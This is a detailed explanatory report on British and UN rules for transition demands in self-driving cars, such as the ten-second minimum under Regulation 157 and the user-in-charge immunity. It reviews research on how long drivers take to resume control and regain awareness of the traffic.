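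An ordinary motorist could find the immunity hard to prove. A defendant who relies on it must prove that they were the user-in-charge and that the transition period had not expired after a valid demand. A defendant who says the alert never sounded therefore has to prove it, probably from the car's data. But one who says the car dealt unsafely with a missed demand need only produce enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove the claim beyond reasonable doubt.

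Parliament did not adopt the special Scottish defence for medical emergencies proposed in Recommendation 49. Part 2 of the Act contains no such defence for any part of Great Britain, so a person who has a stroke during the transition period must rely on the existing law. The Act follows the Commissions in withdrawing the immunity from people who tamper with the system. Someone who could not reasonably have known that the authorities had suspended the car's authorisation keeps the immunity.

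### Where implementation stood in late 2026

Section 7 was not in force at Royal Assent, and the official online text still marked it as "prospective" in April 2026. The Secretary of State cannot authorise any vehicle until a Statement of Safety Principles is in effect. The statement is statutory guidance on how safely a vehicle must drive itself, and Parliament must approve the first version.

The government published a draft on 17 June 2026 and invited responses until 9 September, according to the Department for Transport's *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026). The draft contains ten principles on matters such as obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards and interacting safely with the emergency services. Its overall standard is equivalent to that of careful and competent human drivers. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought this too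 low, but the department argued that it is higher than the standard of the average driver, because the average includes people who are distracted or drunk. It rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, partly because British deployments would be too small to show whether a manufacturer had met it.

The draft principles will not set the length of a transition demand. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles consultation* (2026) explains that they concern how the vehicle drives itself, and leaves the handover to the wider regulatory framework. The ninth principle comes closest, since under it a vehicle should recognise its limits and have a strategy for when it may exceed them. A car could satisfy that by issuing a demand in good time, but the principle does not specify how much time is enough.

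The rules for users-in-charge were at an earlier stage. The Department for Transport's call for evidence, *Developing the automated vehicles regulatory framework* (2025), ran from 4 December 2025 to 5 March 2026. The department asked for evidence on how safely people resume control, whether they need special training and whether any current bans on non-driving activities should be lifted for users-in-charge. Its starting position was that a user-in-charge must stay awake and in the driving seat, and may use the built-in screen but not a mobile phone. In June 2026 it said that a consultation on the details of authorisation was still to come.

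The full framework is expected in late 2027, according to a summary of the Transport Committee's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses, Department for Transport* (2026). In September 2026 the principles were still a draft, so the Secretary of State could not lawfully authorise a feature with a user-in-charge. With so much of the framework unfinished, an authorisation before the end of 2026 was very unlikely.

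### A transition demand under UN Regulation 157

While the British rules remain unfinished, UN Regulation 157 is the most detailed law on how a transition demand should work. The version that took effect in January 2023 sets out the following sequence for when the driver does not respond and the car has no severe failure.

| Time since the demand | What the system does |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Gives a visual signal plus a sound, a haptic signal or both; suspends films and other activities on the car's own screens; continues driving |
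| 4 seconds at the latest | Escalates the warning, which must now include a haptic signal unless the car is stationary |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | Begins a minimum risk manoeuvre and switches on the hazard lights |
| When the car has stopped | Switches itself off and leaves the hazard lights on; the driver cannot reactivate it until the next time they start the engine |

The four-second rule partly addresses the Law Commissions' concern about deaf users. But someone who can perceive only the haptic signal might still lose four of the ten seconds a hearing person gets. A British regulator applying section 7 would have reason to require the haptic signal from the start.

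A manufacturer can allow more than ten seconds. The regulation separately requires the demand to begin early enough to give "sufficient time" for a safe transition to manual driving, so a company could not defend a dangerous handover merely by showing that its car waited ten seconds. Because the regulation does not define "sufficient", an inspector can easily check only the ten-second minimum.

The demand continues until the driver switches the system off or the manoeuvre starts. The driver can still take over during the manoeuvre. The car should slow down gently, but it may brake sharply for a moment to get the driver's attention. If it can change lanes during the manoeuvre, it must look for the safest place to stop in the circumstances, which might be a hard shoulder. It should normally wait three seconds after starting the manoeuvre before it begins to change lanes.

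The person can also trigger a demand without meaning to, by pressing the brake or accelerator beyond a set threshold or by using the indicator. The manufacturer has to choose thresholds that guard against accidental contact. In an authorised British car, an unintended demand would also have a legal effect, because it would start the transition period.

### Driver availability and attentiveness

An ALKS must not activate unless the driver is in the seat with the belt fastened and is available to take over. It must then keep checking for the signs of availability described earlier, and the manufacturer must justify its choice of signs with evidence.

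The availability check is easy to pass, since a person absorbed in a film still blinks and moves their head. It can detect a driver who has passed out, and perhaps one who has fallen asleep, but it gives little indication of how quickly an awake driver could understand what is happening on the road.

The regulation has a different test for attentiveness, which the driver passes by looking mainly at the road ahead, looking at the mirrors or turning their head mainly towards the driving task. The system uses this test when the driver takes hold of the wheel during a transition demand without steering or braking. It can also consider attentiveness when deciding how hard the driver must steer to override the system. This test is closer to one of situational awareness, but only of its first level, perception.

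Section 7 of the British Act does not require driver monitoring. The Secretary of State could add this requirement by regulation, and a car type-approved under Regulation 157 would need driver monitoring anyway. A feature approved under other rules might not have it.

### Severe failures and imminent collisions

After a severe failure, the car may begin stopping without the ten-second wait, but it must still try to enable a safe handover. The manufacturer must declare in advance which failures it will treat this way. The exception is unavoidable because a car with failed brakes or no power cannot drive normally for another ten seconds.

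When a collision is imminent, however, the regulation requires the system itself to carry out an emergency manoeuvre, by braking as hard as necessary, steering around the obstacle or both. It defines the risk as imminent when braking at less than 5 metres per second squared could not avoid the collision. The system may block a handover until the danger has passed, and it may suppress driver input that would cause a collision. It continues to drive after the emergency is over.

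A car that detects roadworks cones 250 metres ahead at 70 mph can give the driver ten seconds to take over by slowing down. If it kept its speed, it would have just under five seconds before it needed to brake at 5 metres per second squared, the threshold for an emergency. If it braked at a steady 2 metres per second squared as soon as it detected the cones, it would stop about 5 metres short of them after nearly 16 seconds. A driver who took over at the ten-second mark would be taking control of a car doing about 25 mph, 37 metres from the cones and already braking in motorway traffic.

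### Ten seconds at 60 km/h and at 130 km/h

The original regulation took effect on 22 January 2021 and covered speeds up to 60 km/h, so in practice it applied to motorway congestion. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*, a record on a website that tracks vehicle regulations, lists three supplements before the revision of 4 January 2023. One supplement extended the regulation to more types of vehicle. The revision raised the speed limit to 130 km/h and added rules for changing lanes.

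The minimum stayed at ten seconds. The Law Commissions described a ten-second wait in 2020, when the limit was 60 km/h, and the 2023 text has the same figure for every speed. The United Nations has adopted four supplements to that text, the latest in June 2025. According to GlobalAutoRegs, they deal with data about lane changes, references to other regulations, electromagnetic interference, restarting the engine, and the roads on which cars may change lanes. None of its descriptions mentions transition demands.

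There is a case for using the same ten-second minimum at every speed. The time a person needs to put down a magazine does not depend on the car's speed, and for planned events the demand already has to come earlier in a faster car. But at higher speeds the driver has more road to understand, and stopping in a live lane is more dangerous. The drafters addressed the danger of stopping by allowing speeds above 60 km/h only if the car can change lanes during a minimum risk manoeuvre. This also partly answers British insurers' objection to ALKS, although such a car may still stop in its lane if moving over would be more dangerous.

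They did not address the first problem, although they adjusted other times for speed. For instance, the minimum gap to the vehicle in front rises from 1 second at 7.2 km/h to 1.6 seconds at 60 km/h.

Neither the introduction to the UN regulation nor its clauses on transition demands explain why the minimum is ten seconds. Some research reviews have judged ten seconds adequate, but those clauses cite no research. The Department for Transport calls the rule "a de facto international benchmark", which describes its influence but not the reason for the figure. The Law Commissions' early suggestion of at least ten seconds matched the UN figure, so their agreement is not independent evidence that ten seconds is right.

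### The newer UN regulation has moved away from a fixed minimum

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted a broader regulation on automated driving systems, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) gives its number as 185. The regulation covers vehicles from cars to heavy lorries and is not limited to motorway lane keeping. The British government expected it to come into force in early 2027.

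The regulation relies more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring of cars in use than on strict tests with pass marks, according to a Japanese delegate who helped lead the drafting and whose account appears in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Transition demands appear to be treated the same way. In December 2025 the Department for Transport reported that the draft set no minimum transition period and left the manufacturer to justify one in its safety case. This is close to what the Law Commissions recommended nearly four years earlier, and it depends just as heavily on a rigorous regulator.

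The new regulation could also let manufacturers avoid the ten-second rule. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) records a proposal, sent for a vote in June 2026, that Regulation 157 should not apply to an ALKS approved under the newer rules. If that takes effect, a manufacturer could seek approval under the new regulation and argue for eight seconds or twenty, based on evidence about its own system.

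Britain could still keep its own minimum under section 7. In its call for evidence, the Department for Transport asked whether the rules should state a value, what it should be, and whether the demand should vary with the situation or the user-in-charge. A fixed British minimum would give users a protection that the new UN regulation apparently lacks. But it would be in tension with the government's preference for common international standards, and the department would have to find its own justification for the number, since Regulation 157 does not provide one.

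## Reviews and meta-analyses of takeover time

Several teams have combined the many studies of takeover time, either by comparing them in prose or by meta-analysis, which pools their results statistically. The teams largely agree about what slows drivers down. It is much harder to use this research to set a safe transition period for the British rules, because most experiments timed how soon people steered or braked, and people may do either before they are ready to drive.

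### The search for a standard figure

Kinnear and colleagues at the transport research company TRL completed their review for the Department for Transport in December 2020, and TRL published it in April 2021. The department wanted to know which activities people could safely do while an ALKS was driving at up to 60 km/h. The researchers searched mainly for work from 2010 onwards, screened it for quality and relevance, and kept 40 papers.

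They concluded that there is "no single, accepted takeover time", and the Law Commissions had this conclusion available to them. The time depends on the situation, including the traffic, the alert and what the person was doing, and on the person's age, experience and skill. An experiment can control only some of these factors, so each one measures takeover time for a particular combination. Researchers also stop timing at different points.

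In the review, one group of researchers recommended a demand 5.7 to 8.8 seconds before the person has to take over, while others found average takeover times of 2.1 to 4.1 seconds. The longer figures are time budgets and the shorter ones are takeover times, so both could be right. Experiments did disagree about whether the type of task affected takeover time. Two found that people took over later after tasks that used their eyes and hands than after tasks that involved listening and thinking, but a third found no statistically significant difference.

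Walch and colleagues (2017), who reviewed 17 studies, came closest to giving a standard figure. Kinnear and colleagues report that Walch's team thought ten seconds seemed an adequate time budget, but added that the driver's state and the circumstances affect the ability to take over.

This gives some support to the ten-second minimum in UN Regulation 157, although the two periods end differently. In many experiments the time budget runs out when the car reaches an obstacle, so a driver who responds too late crashes. An ALKS car only starts its minimum risk manoeuvre after ten seconds. Missing the regulation's ten-second deadline is therefore less dangerous than missing a ten-second deadline in a typical simulator experiment.

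### Pooling 129 studies

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, thought the earlier reviews were too small to settle such disagreements. The largest covered 25 studies. Another, which concluded that a fully distracted driver needs at least seven seconds, covered only eleven. Zhang and colleagues found 129 usable studies with 4,556 participants. Nearly all the studies took place in driving simulators, and only five used real cars.

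To qualify, a study had to involve automation at Level 2 or above, with the driver's hands off the wheel and feet off the pedals. The driver then had to take over in response to a request or a critical event on the road. Takeover time ran from the start of that request or event until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The researchers excluded experiments that presented an obstacle and an alert at different moments, because it was unclear which one the driver had responded to.

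The 129 studies supplied 520 average takeover times because most tested several conditions, such as driving with and without a phone. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds. Most were fairly close together. *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation* (Soares, Lobo and colleagues, 2021) collected 150 averages from 36 simulator papers, and three quarters of them fell between 1.5 and 3.5 seconds.

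The extremes come from very different tasks, although both figures count as takeover times under the same definition. In one experiment, participants had to brake when they saw a prominent red stop sign, and took 0.87 seconds on average. In another, participants had a 60-second countdown and took 19.8 seconds.

Zhang and colleagues analysed the data in three ways, first by comparing conditions within the same experiment. If the only difference between two groups is that one was holding a phone, the phone is the likely cause of any delay. But each comparison drew on only 4 to 17 studies.

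They then looked for correlations across all 520 averages, which used far more data but made causes harder to separate. For example, low-fidelity simulators tend to be in universities, where the participants are often students, so an apparent effect of the simulator could be an effect of age. Finally, they built a linear mixed-effects model, which estimated the effect of each factor with the others held constant and allowed for unexplained differences between studies.

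### What speeds people up or slows them down

The table gives results from the comparisons within experiments and from the model. The model's baseline takeover time is 2.15 seconds. This is for an urgent Level 3 takeover with an audible alert and no other traffic, when the driver is doing a visual task that leaves their hands free.

| Change | Comparison within experiments | Model, from a baseline of 2.15 seconds |
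|---|---|---|
| More time or less urgency | 1.35 s slower | 0.60 s slower at medium urgency; 1.28 s slower at low urgency |
| Using a handheld device | 1.33 s slower | 0.56 s slower |
| Doing something visual with hands free | 0.29 s slower than doing nothing | 0.20 s slower |
| Taking over for the second time | 1.00 s faster than the first time | Not included |
| Audible alert | 1.41 s faster than a visual alert alone | 0.51 s faster |
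| Vibrating alert | 1.41 s faster than a visual alert alone | 0.35 s faster when added to a sound |
| Other traffic to allow for | 0.49 s slower | 0.43 s slower |
| Being older | No clear difference | No significant effect |

All three analyses linked handheld devices with slower takeovers, probably because moving the arms back to the controls takes longer than noticing and understanding the alert. Zhang and colleagues recommended banning handheld activities wherever a takeover could be urgent and suggested a mounted display instead.

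The effect of a previous takeover makes it risky to apply these averages to the public. In 92 of the 129 studies, researchers tested the same people under more than one condition, so many of the recorded takeovers were not a person's first. A driver facing a new car's first transition demand may well be slower than the published average. Kinnear and colleagues describe the effect of a previous takeover as an effect of experience with automated or assisted technologies such as adaptive cruise control. That claim is broader than the evidence, which compared takeovers in the same experiment.

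The figures for alerts are uncertain because the 1.41-second differences come from five or fewer studies each, and the model's estimates are much smaller. Both sets of figures still support the Law Commissions' view that a dashboard light is not enough.

Six experiments compared age groups, some as far apart as 20 and 70, and found no consistent difference, which is surprising because reactions generally slow with age. Zhang and colleagues suggest that older drivers may be more cautious and take over promptly even when they could wait, or may become less absorbed in other activities. They had little evidence on drivers over 80 and thought future studies should include them.

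The model predicts the logarithm of takeover time, so its effects multiply. A handheld device makes the takeover about 1.26 times as long, other traffic 1.20 times, and medium rather than high urgency 1.28 times. For a driver holding a tablet in traffic, with 8 to 15 seconds to respond, the model predicts an average takeover time of about 4.2 seconds. That is well under ten seconds, but some drivers would take longer, and the figure covers only the time until the driver's first action.

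### Why people given longer take longer

The most awkward result for a regulator is the effect of the time budget, since the length of the transition period may itself change how long people take. An earlier review by Eriksson and Stanton (2017), which Zhang and colleagues summarise, shows the pattern:

| Time budget | Average takeover time |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 1.14 seconds |
| 4 seconds | 2.05 seconds |
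| 6 seconds | 2.69 seconds |
| 7 seconds | 3.04 seconds |

Zhang and colleagues favour an explanation taken from research on braking in ordinary cars, which distinguishes what drivers are able to do from what they are motivated to do. People act as fast as they can when a collision is two seconds away, but if they have longer, they check their mirrors and adjust their seats before taking over. Kinnear and colleagues add that some people use the time to finish what they were doing. Measurements of takeover time do not distinguish between these delays, although checking a mirror makes the takeover safer and finishing a text message does not.

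Kinnear and colleagues overstate the case when they conclude that drivers typically use all the time available. In Eriksson and Stanton's figures, people given seven seconds took over after about three. According to *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021), earlier meta-analyses found that each extra second of warning lengthened the takeover time by only 0.2 to 0.3 seconds. At that rate, a person given five more seconds would take over 1 to 1.5 seconds later, leaving at least 3.5 of the extra seconds unused.

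The increase may also level off. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, lists an experiment in which the average takeover time was 2.07 seconds with a time budget of 3 seconds, 2.98 with 7, 3.47 with 11 and 3.08 with 15. But a visible countdown might encourage people to wait, as the 19.8-second average with the 60-second countdown suggests.

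A short measured time therefore shows how fast drivers act when they have to, not the minimum time they need to take over safely. Several studies found that drivers with little time or a heavy mental workload responded quickly but hazardously, braking or steering severely. A long measured time is no better a guide, because a driver who takes over after an unhurried 20 seconds might have managed safely in eight.

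Average takeover times can also be misleading when time budgets are short, because some drivers fail to respond in time. Zhang and colleagues point out that studies left these drivers out of the reported averages. Suppose ten people have five seconds to avoid a stationary car. Nine brake after 2 seconds, and the tenth never reacts and hits it. The reported average would be 2 seconds, because it would exclude the person who most needed a longer budget.

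To find out how much time drivers need, researchers have to vary the time budget and measure how well people drive afterwards. Weaver and DeLucia (2020), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Takeover Performance During Conditionally Automated Driving*, pooled 51 experiments on Level 3 automation from 48 articles and examined both the timing and the quality of takeovers. They found only weak evidence that shorter time budgets made performance worse. They still recommended giving drivers more time, which is a sensible precaution, but they did not identify how much time makes a takeover safe.

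### When the average rises, so does the spread

Of the 520 average takeover times that Zhang and colleagues collected, 397 came with a standard deviation, which measures how much individual times vary around the average. Longer averages tended to have larger standard deviations, with a correlation of 0.82 (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship). The average was 0.87 seconds and the standard deviation 0.24 seconds in the stop-sign experiment, compared with 19.8 and 9.3 seconds with the 60-second countdown.

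A company therefore could not add the same safety margin to the average takeover time for every activity. If watching a film delays the average driver by a second, it probably delays the slowest drivers by more, so the margin needs to grow as well.

Some of this relationship may come from the design of the experiments. Takeover times cannot fall below zero, and an experiment with a five-second budget cannot record a ten-second takeover. Urgent scenarios therefore tend to produce low averages and a narrow spread. A low standard deviation in such an experiment does not show that all drivers would respond equally promptly to a routine demand.

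Zhang and colleagues found the correlation somewhat encouraging because it means researchers can learn something about slower drivers from averages. But they warned that accidents may come from extreme cases, such as a driver asleep at the wheel, and said their analysis could not support general guidelines on a safe time budget. The distribution of takeover times has a long tail of slow responses, which the standard deviation does not describe well.

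### Activities that use the eyes, hands and mind

The Law Commissions wanted each company to allow for the most absorbing permitted activity, so it matters which activities delay drivers most. Weaver and DeLucia found that non-driving activities made takeovers worse, particularly when they placed the same kinds of demands on people as driving. Information that systems gave drivers to help them during the takeover did not affect performance.

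Shi and Bengler (2022), in *Overall Effects of Non-Driving Related Activities’ Characteristics on Takeover Performance*, quantified the differences between activities at Level 3 using Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. This measure lets researchers compare experiments with very different ranges of takeover time.

| Comparison | Effect on takeover time (Cohen's d) | Studies |
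|---|---|---|
| Active task rather than monitoring the road | 0.663 longer | 12 |
| Having to put something away first | 0.625 longer | 11 |
| Visual rather than non-visual task | 0.326 longer | 9 |
| Task that uses different mental processes from driving | 0.096 longer | 22 |

An effect of 0.663 is moderate. If takeover times were normally distributed, a randomly chosen person doing an active task would have about a 68% chance of being slower than a randomly chosen person monitoring the road, compared with 50% if the task made no difference.

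The last effect in the table is tiny, and it seems to conflict with Weaver and DeLucia's result. Shi and Bengler reasoned that switching to driving should be easier from a similar task. Playing Tetris uses visual and spatial skills, as driving does, whereas listening to music does not. But someone listening to music can look at the road before the demand comes, and this matters more than how similar the task is to driving. Shi and Bengler's estimate for visual tasks is more than three times their estimate for dissimilar ones. They also measured only takeover time, while Weaver and DeLucia included how well people drove.

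Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Non-driving-related tasks and drivers’ takeover time*, classified activities by their visual, auditory, motor (using the hands) and mental demands. Across 42 papers, people took longer to take over after tasks that were both visual and mental, such as reading from a fixed screen, and longer still after tasks that also used their hands, such as typing a message. The researchers also tested seven other factors that might alter these effects, but most made no significant difference across scenarios.

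A driver reading a magazine does badly on all of these measures, because reading occupies the eyes and mind and the driver has to put the magazine down before steering. Shi and Bengler suggest giving drivers a place to store such items quickly. A regulator could easily check for a storage pocket, but it would reduce only the physical part of the delay.

### The takeover buffer

Liang and colleagues approach the problem from the other end by asking how much time a system should offer. They argue against a fixed time budget because people and situations vary too much. Instead, the system would predict how long this driver needs in this situation and add a margin, which they call the takeover buffer:

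time budget = takeover time + takeover buffer

If the system predicted a takeover time of 4 seconds and used a buffer of 6 seconds, it would issue the demand 10 seconds before the car reached its limit. The buffer allows for errors in the prediction and gives the driver time to steady the car and carry out a manoeuvre without rushing.

Liang and colleagues expect outcomes to follow an inverted U as the time budget increases. When the budget is much shorter than the person's takeover time, people overreact or crash. Outcomes improve as the budget grows past the takeover time, then peak. After that, extra time adds little safety, makes the handover inefficient, and may lead people to dismiss an early demand as a false alarm.

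They drew this curve from a reading of the literature and did not fit it to data. The curve combines safety with comfort and efficiency, and they expected safety to stay high for periods longer than the one at the peak. A regulator concerned mainly with collisions therefore has less reason to worry about a long period than the curve's shape suggests, unless people really do ignore early demands, which would be dangerous.

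Liang and colleagues estimated the buffer by subtracting the takeover time from the recommended time budget in each of ten studies. The average buffer was 6.00 seconds and the average takeover time 2.65 seconds, which implies a budget of about 8.7 seconds. They suggest that the best buffer may be two to three times the takeover time.

That estimate is weaker than it looks because it depends heavily on which budgets the experimenters tested. In eight of the ten studies, the recommended budget was at least as long as the longest one tested. Researchers who compared 4 seconds with 7 recommended 7, and those who compared 4 with 8 recommended 8. They could tell that the longer budget was better, but not whether it was long enough. One study tested budgets of up to 15 seconds and recommended 15, which gives a buffer of almost 12 seconds. Without that study, the average buffer falls to about 5.3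 seconds.

The calculation also uses the average takeover time for every driver. With a budget of 8.7 seconds, someone who takes over after 2.7 seconds has 6 left, while someone who needs 7 has less than 2. An adaptive system is meant to solve this by alerting slower drivers earlier, but it must first predict who will be slow. Sensors on the steering wheel and pedals are well tested for this purpose. Liang and colleagues describe two other methods as still emerging: using cameras to follow a driver's visual attention and using wearable devices to assess their mental state. Even a perfect prediction of takeover time would not help if the system detected the hazard too late.

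### What the averages leave out

The 2.72-second average mostly reflects emergencies. Of the 492 averages that Zhang and colleagues could classify by urgency, 295 came from high-urgency situations, in which people had at most eight seconds before a collision or were told to react as fast as possible. Only 83 came from low-urgency situations, with no foreseeable collision or at least 15 seconds to avoid one. The average takeover time was 2.25 seconds at high urgency and 3.95 seconds at low urgency. A planned handover before a motorway exit is a low-urgency situation, so the overall average is a poor guide to how long it takes.

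Averages also hide slow drivers, even when an experiment includes them. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) reports that individual times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds in Eriksson and Stanton's (2017) experiment on non-emergency takeovers. Eriksson and Stanton argued that researchers should report the full distribution. Zhang and colleagues asked for data on every takeover, so that later researchers could study the slowest ones directly.

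Takeover quality is even harder to combine across studies because fewer of them measure it. Only eight of the 36 papers that Soares and colleagues reviewed reported how many people crashed. Four of those eight recorded no crashes, while in the others the crash rate reached 60% in some conditions. They found shorter takeover times and lower crash rates in simpler experiments, which used low-fidelity simulators and gave people nothing else to do. A regulator who relied on such experiments would probably underestimate how hard it is to take over in traffic while holding a phone.

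The choice of studies and methods can reverse a result. Zhang and colleagues found slower takeovers when drivers had to allow for other traffic, but *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covered 51 studies, found faster takeovers at higher traffic volumes. These are different measures of traffic, since a busy road may have no car in the lane the driver wants to enter. The 51-study meta-analysis also found that alerts cut takeover time by 64.7%, whereas Zhang and colleagues found a reduction of 0.58 seconds, about a fifth of their overall average.

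Some of the reviews rely on earlier ones, so their agreement is not always independent confirmation. Kinnear and colleagues took several of their main conclusions on takeover time from Zhang and colleagues. Liang and colleagues drew on six earlier reviews, including those by Zhang, by Weaver and DeLucia, and by Hu. The warning about handheld devices therefore rests on fewer separate experiments than the number of reviews repeating it suggests, although the physical explanation for it is strong.

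## Simulator experiments on regaining control and awareness

Most of the pooled takeover times end when the driver first brakes, steers or presses a button. Some researchers also recorded when drivers looked up, when they first checked a mirror and how well they drove afterwards. In urgent experiments, drivers put their hands on the wheel within two seconds on average. Working out what the surrounding traffic is doing takes between 7 and 20 seconds, depending on how researchers define awareness.

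### Reactions in an emergency

Much of the early work was about emergencies. Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013), in *“Take over!”*, put 32 BMW employees in a moving simulator. The car drove itself at 120 km/h on a three-lane motorway while they did a visual search task on a screen, which half of them held. After about 14 minutes, the vehicle in front swerved away to reveal a crash in their lane, and their car beeped. Half the participants had five seconds before hitting the crashed vehicles, and the other half had seven. The next lane was empty, so they could brake or steer around the crash.

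When drivers had five seconds to take over, they first braked after 2.06 seconds on average and first steered after 2.27. When they had seven seconds, they braked after 3.10 and steered after 3.65. They used more than half of the extra two seconds before acting, but still had more time left for the manoeuvre.

Drivers in both groups reacted fast enough but drove roughly. Gold and colleagues measured each driver's peak acceleration, which combines braking and cornering and shows how close the tyres came to losing grip. They compared the results with those of a group who drove the same road manually and came upon the same crash without an alert.

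| Time before the crash | After automated driving | Driving manually throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 6.81 m/s² | 2.89 m/s² |
| 7 seconds | 5.67 m/s² | 1.78 m/s² |

People who took over with seven seconds' notice drove more violently than manual drivers who had only five, most likely because the manual drivers already knew what was around them. Most drivers who changed lanes after automated driving did not look over their shoulder first, so they could have hit a car in their blind spot. In the five-second group, three people stopped unnecessarily or swerved onto the hard shoulder.

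The manual groups had only five people at five seconds and eight at seven. The difference between 6.81 and 5.67 was also not statistically significant, so the experiment does not show that two more seconds made the takeovers gentler. An earlier simulator study by Damböck and colleagues (2012) had found that people given six to eight seconds drove no differently from manual drivers. The later result cast some doubt on whether seven seconds is enough.

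Zeeb, Buchner and Schrauf (2015), in *What determines the take-over time?*, examined why some drivers take over more slowly than others. They analysed data from 89 drivers aged 20 to 72 in a moving simulator at the carmaker Daimler. Participants used a knob to type text and search the internet on the car's central screen while the car followed an SUV. They had two easy takeovers with 12 seconds' notice. The third was an emergency, in which the SUV pulled out just before a broken-down car and left them between 4.9 and 6.6 seconds to avoid a collision. A convoy filled the next lane, so they could only brake.

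These drivers looked at the road after 0.69 seconds on average and touched the wheel after 1.14 seconds. Zeeb's team cite a 2014 experiment by Gold and Bengler in which drivers took a little longer to touch the wheel: 1.5 seconds when they had five seconds to take over, and 1.8 seconds when they had seven. The Daimler drivers had practised twice that day and had only a knob to let go of, which may explain the difference.

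Zeeb and colleagues then grouped the drivers by how they had divided their attention in the minute before the alert. The longest spell without a glance at the road averaged 44 seconds among the least attentive drivers and 9 seconds among the most attentive. Both groups reached for the wheel equally fast, but the least attentive took 2.31 seconds to brake, compared with 1.63 seconds for the most attentive. Of the least attentive drivers, 45% crashed, compared with 15% of the most attentive.

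Only two of the drivers who crashed hit the broken-down car. The others collided with vehicles in the next lane. They had physical control of the car but moved into traffic that they had not seen or had not had time to take into account.

Zeeb's team concluded that drivers reach for the wheel almost by reflex, and that distraction instead slows their understanding of the scene. The results fit that explanation, but the drivers chose how often to look up, so those who ignored the road for 44 seconds at a time may be less careful drivers in general. They might have crashed more often even if someone had made them watch the road.

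Both emergencies were harsher than anything an automated lane keeping system (ALKS) should leave to its user. At 120 km/h, a driver given five seconds' notice is 167 metres from the obstacle. If the car kept its speed, UN Regulation 157 would require it to begin an emergency manoeuvre about 1.7 seconds later, before the average driver in either experiment had touched the brake. These experiments are better evidence of how people behave when startled than of how often an ALKS handover would end in a crash.

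### Takeovers without time pressure

By 2017 some researchers were questioning the emphasis on emergencies. A car will hand over control far more often because it is leaving the motorway at the end of a journey than because there is a crash in its lane. In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton tested routine handovers, with no hazard or deadline, on 26 drivers who either read a newspaper or monitored the system until it prompted them to take over.

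People took substantially longer to resume control than in published studies of emergencies, and those with a newspaper were slower and varied more in their times. Individual takeovers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. If a car with a ten-second transition period began to brake from 70 mph at 4 metres per second squared when the period ended, it would have been stationary for nearly eight seconds before the slowest of these people took over.

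The slowest participant took 25.7 seconds but may not have needed that long, since responding slowly had no consequences. The spread is still hard to attribute to surprise or inexperience. The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) reports that requests came every 30 to 45 seconds, so participants would have been used to them. The researchers argued that designers should plan for the range of times, because planning only for the average would disadvantage slower drivers.

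### How long it takes to understand the traffic

In *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) directly tested what people knew about the traffic around them, which cannot be measured by timing a driver's first touch of the brake. Participants did not drive. Instead, 34 people aged 20 to 31 watched animated clips of a three-lane motorway from the driver's viewpoint, with working mirrors. The clips lasted 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds and contained four or six other cars. After each clip, participants placed the cars on a plan of the road and marked whether each was slower than their own car, faster, or moving at the same speed.

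Different kinds of knowledge arrived at different times:

| What participants had to reproduce | Clip length after which longer clips made no significant difference |
|---|---|
| How far to the side each car was, in effect its lane | 3 seconds |
| The number of cars | 7 seconds |
| The positions of the cars | 12 seconds |
| Their relative speeds | None; people were still improving at 20 seconds |

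The order makes sense, since people have to find a car before they can tell whether it is gaining on them. The eye-tracking data were consistent with this. Participants divided their attention about equally between the road and the mirrors in the first few seconds, then looked around less and focused more on the road ahead.

The 20-second figure for speed is the most likely to mislead. The other cars were at most 2.5 metres per second (5.6 mph) faster or slower than the participant's own, and some differed by only half that. A car that is 2.8 mph faster gains about 12 metres in ten seconds, so the difference is hard to notice and seldom urgent. A driver would probably notice a car closing at 20 mph much sooner. Three years later, members of the same team repeated the method with differences of 20 km/h (12 mph), which they considered more typical of real roads.

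The task may also have been harder than driving because participants had to remember every car, including those behind that a driver could often ignore, and had no engine noise to help them. But it may have been easier in other ways, since they were already looking at the screen when the clip began, had nothing to put down and did not have to steer. Lu and colleagues accepted that they had mainly tested perception, the first level of situational awareness. Relative speed matters for projection, the third level, but participants never had to decide which car was a threat.

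Participants who said they had had enough time did not reproduce the traffic noticeably better than those who said they had not. With about 30 participants, the study could have missed a modest relationship, but the result is a reason to be wary of takeover procedures that rely on drivers saying they are ready. Participants who drove more often made smaller errors in distance and speed.

A hazard might sharpen people's awareness by giving them a reason to look, or narrow it by making them stare at the danger. In *Take over! A video-clip study measuring attention, situation awareness, and decision-making*, Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020) tested this with 32 students at Delft University of Technology. Some of the clips ended with a stationary car directly ahead. Participants first had to choose whether to go left, go right, brake or do nothing, and then rebuilt the scene.

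The hazard made little difference except in the one-second clips, where people rebuilt the traffic less well, probably because they had not looked in the rear-view mirror. More importantly for takeovers, the correlations between how well people rebuilt the scene and how often they chose correctly were only low to moderate. A person can choose the free lane without knowing how many cars are behind, or choose badly despite knowing where every car is. The 7 or 20 seconds from the earlier experiment are therefore not simply the time a person needs before they can respond safely.

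Other experiments tested whether drivers noticed hazards. Samuel and colleagues (2016) gave people in a simulator 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before they reached a place where a pedestrian might be hidden. Lu and colleagues report that people needed at least eight seconds to detect this hazard as accurately as they did when they had been driving all along. This is probably better evidence for a regulator than the rebuilding task, because it compares people with how they ordinarily drive and tests a hazard that drivers are supposed to anticipate. It also suggests that a person who takes over after four seconds may drive well until something unexpected happens.

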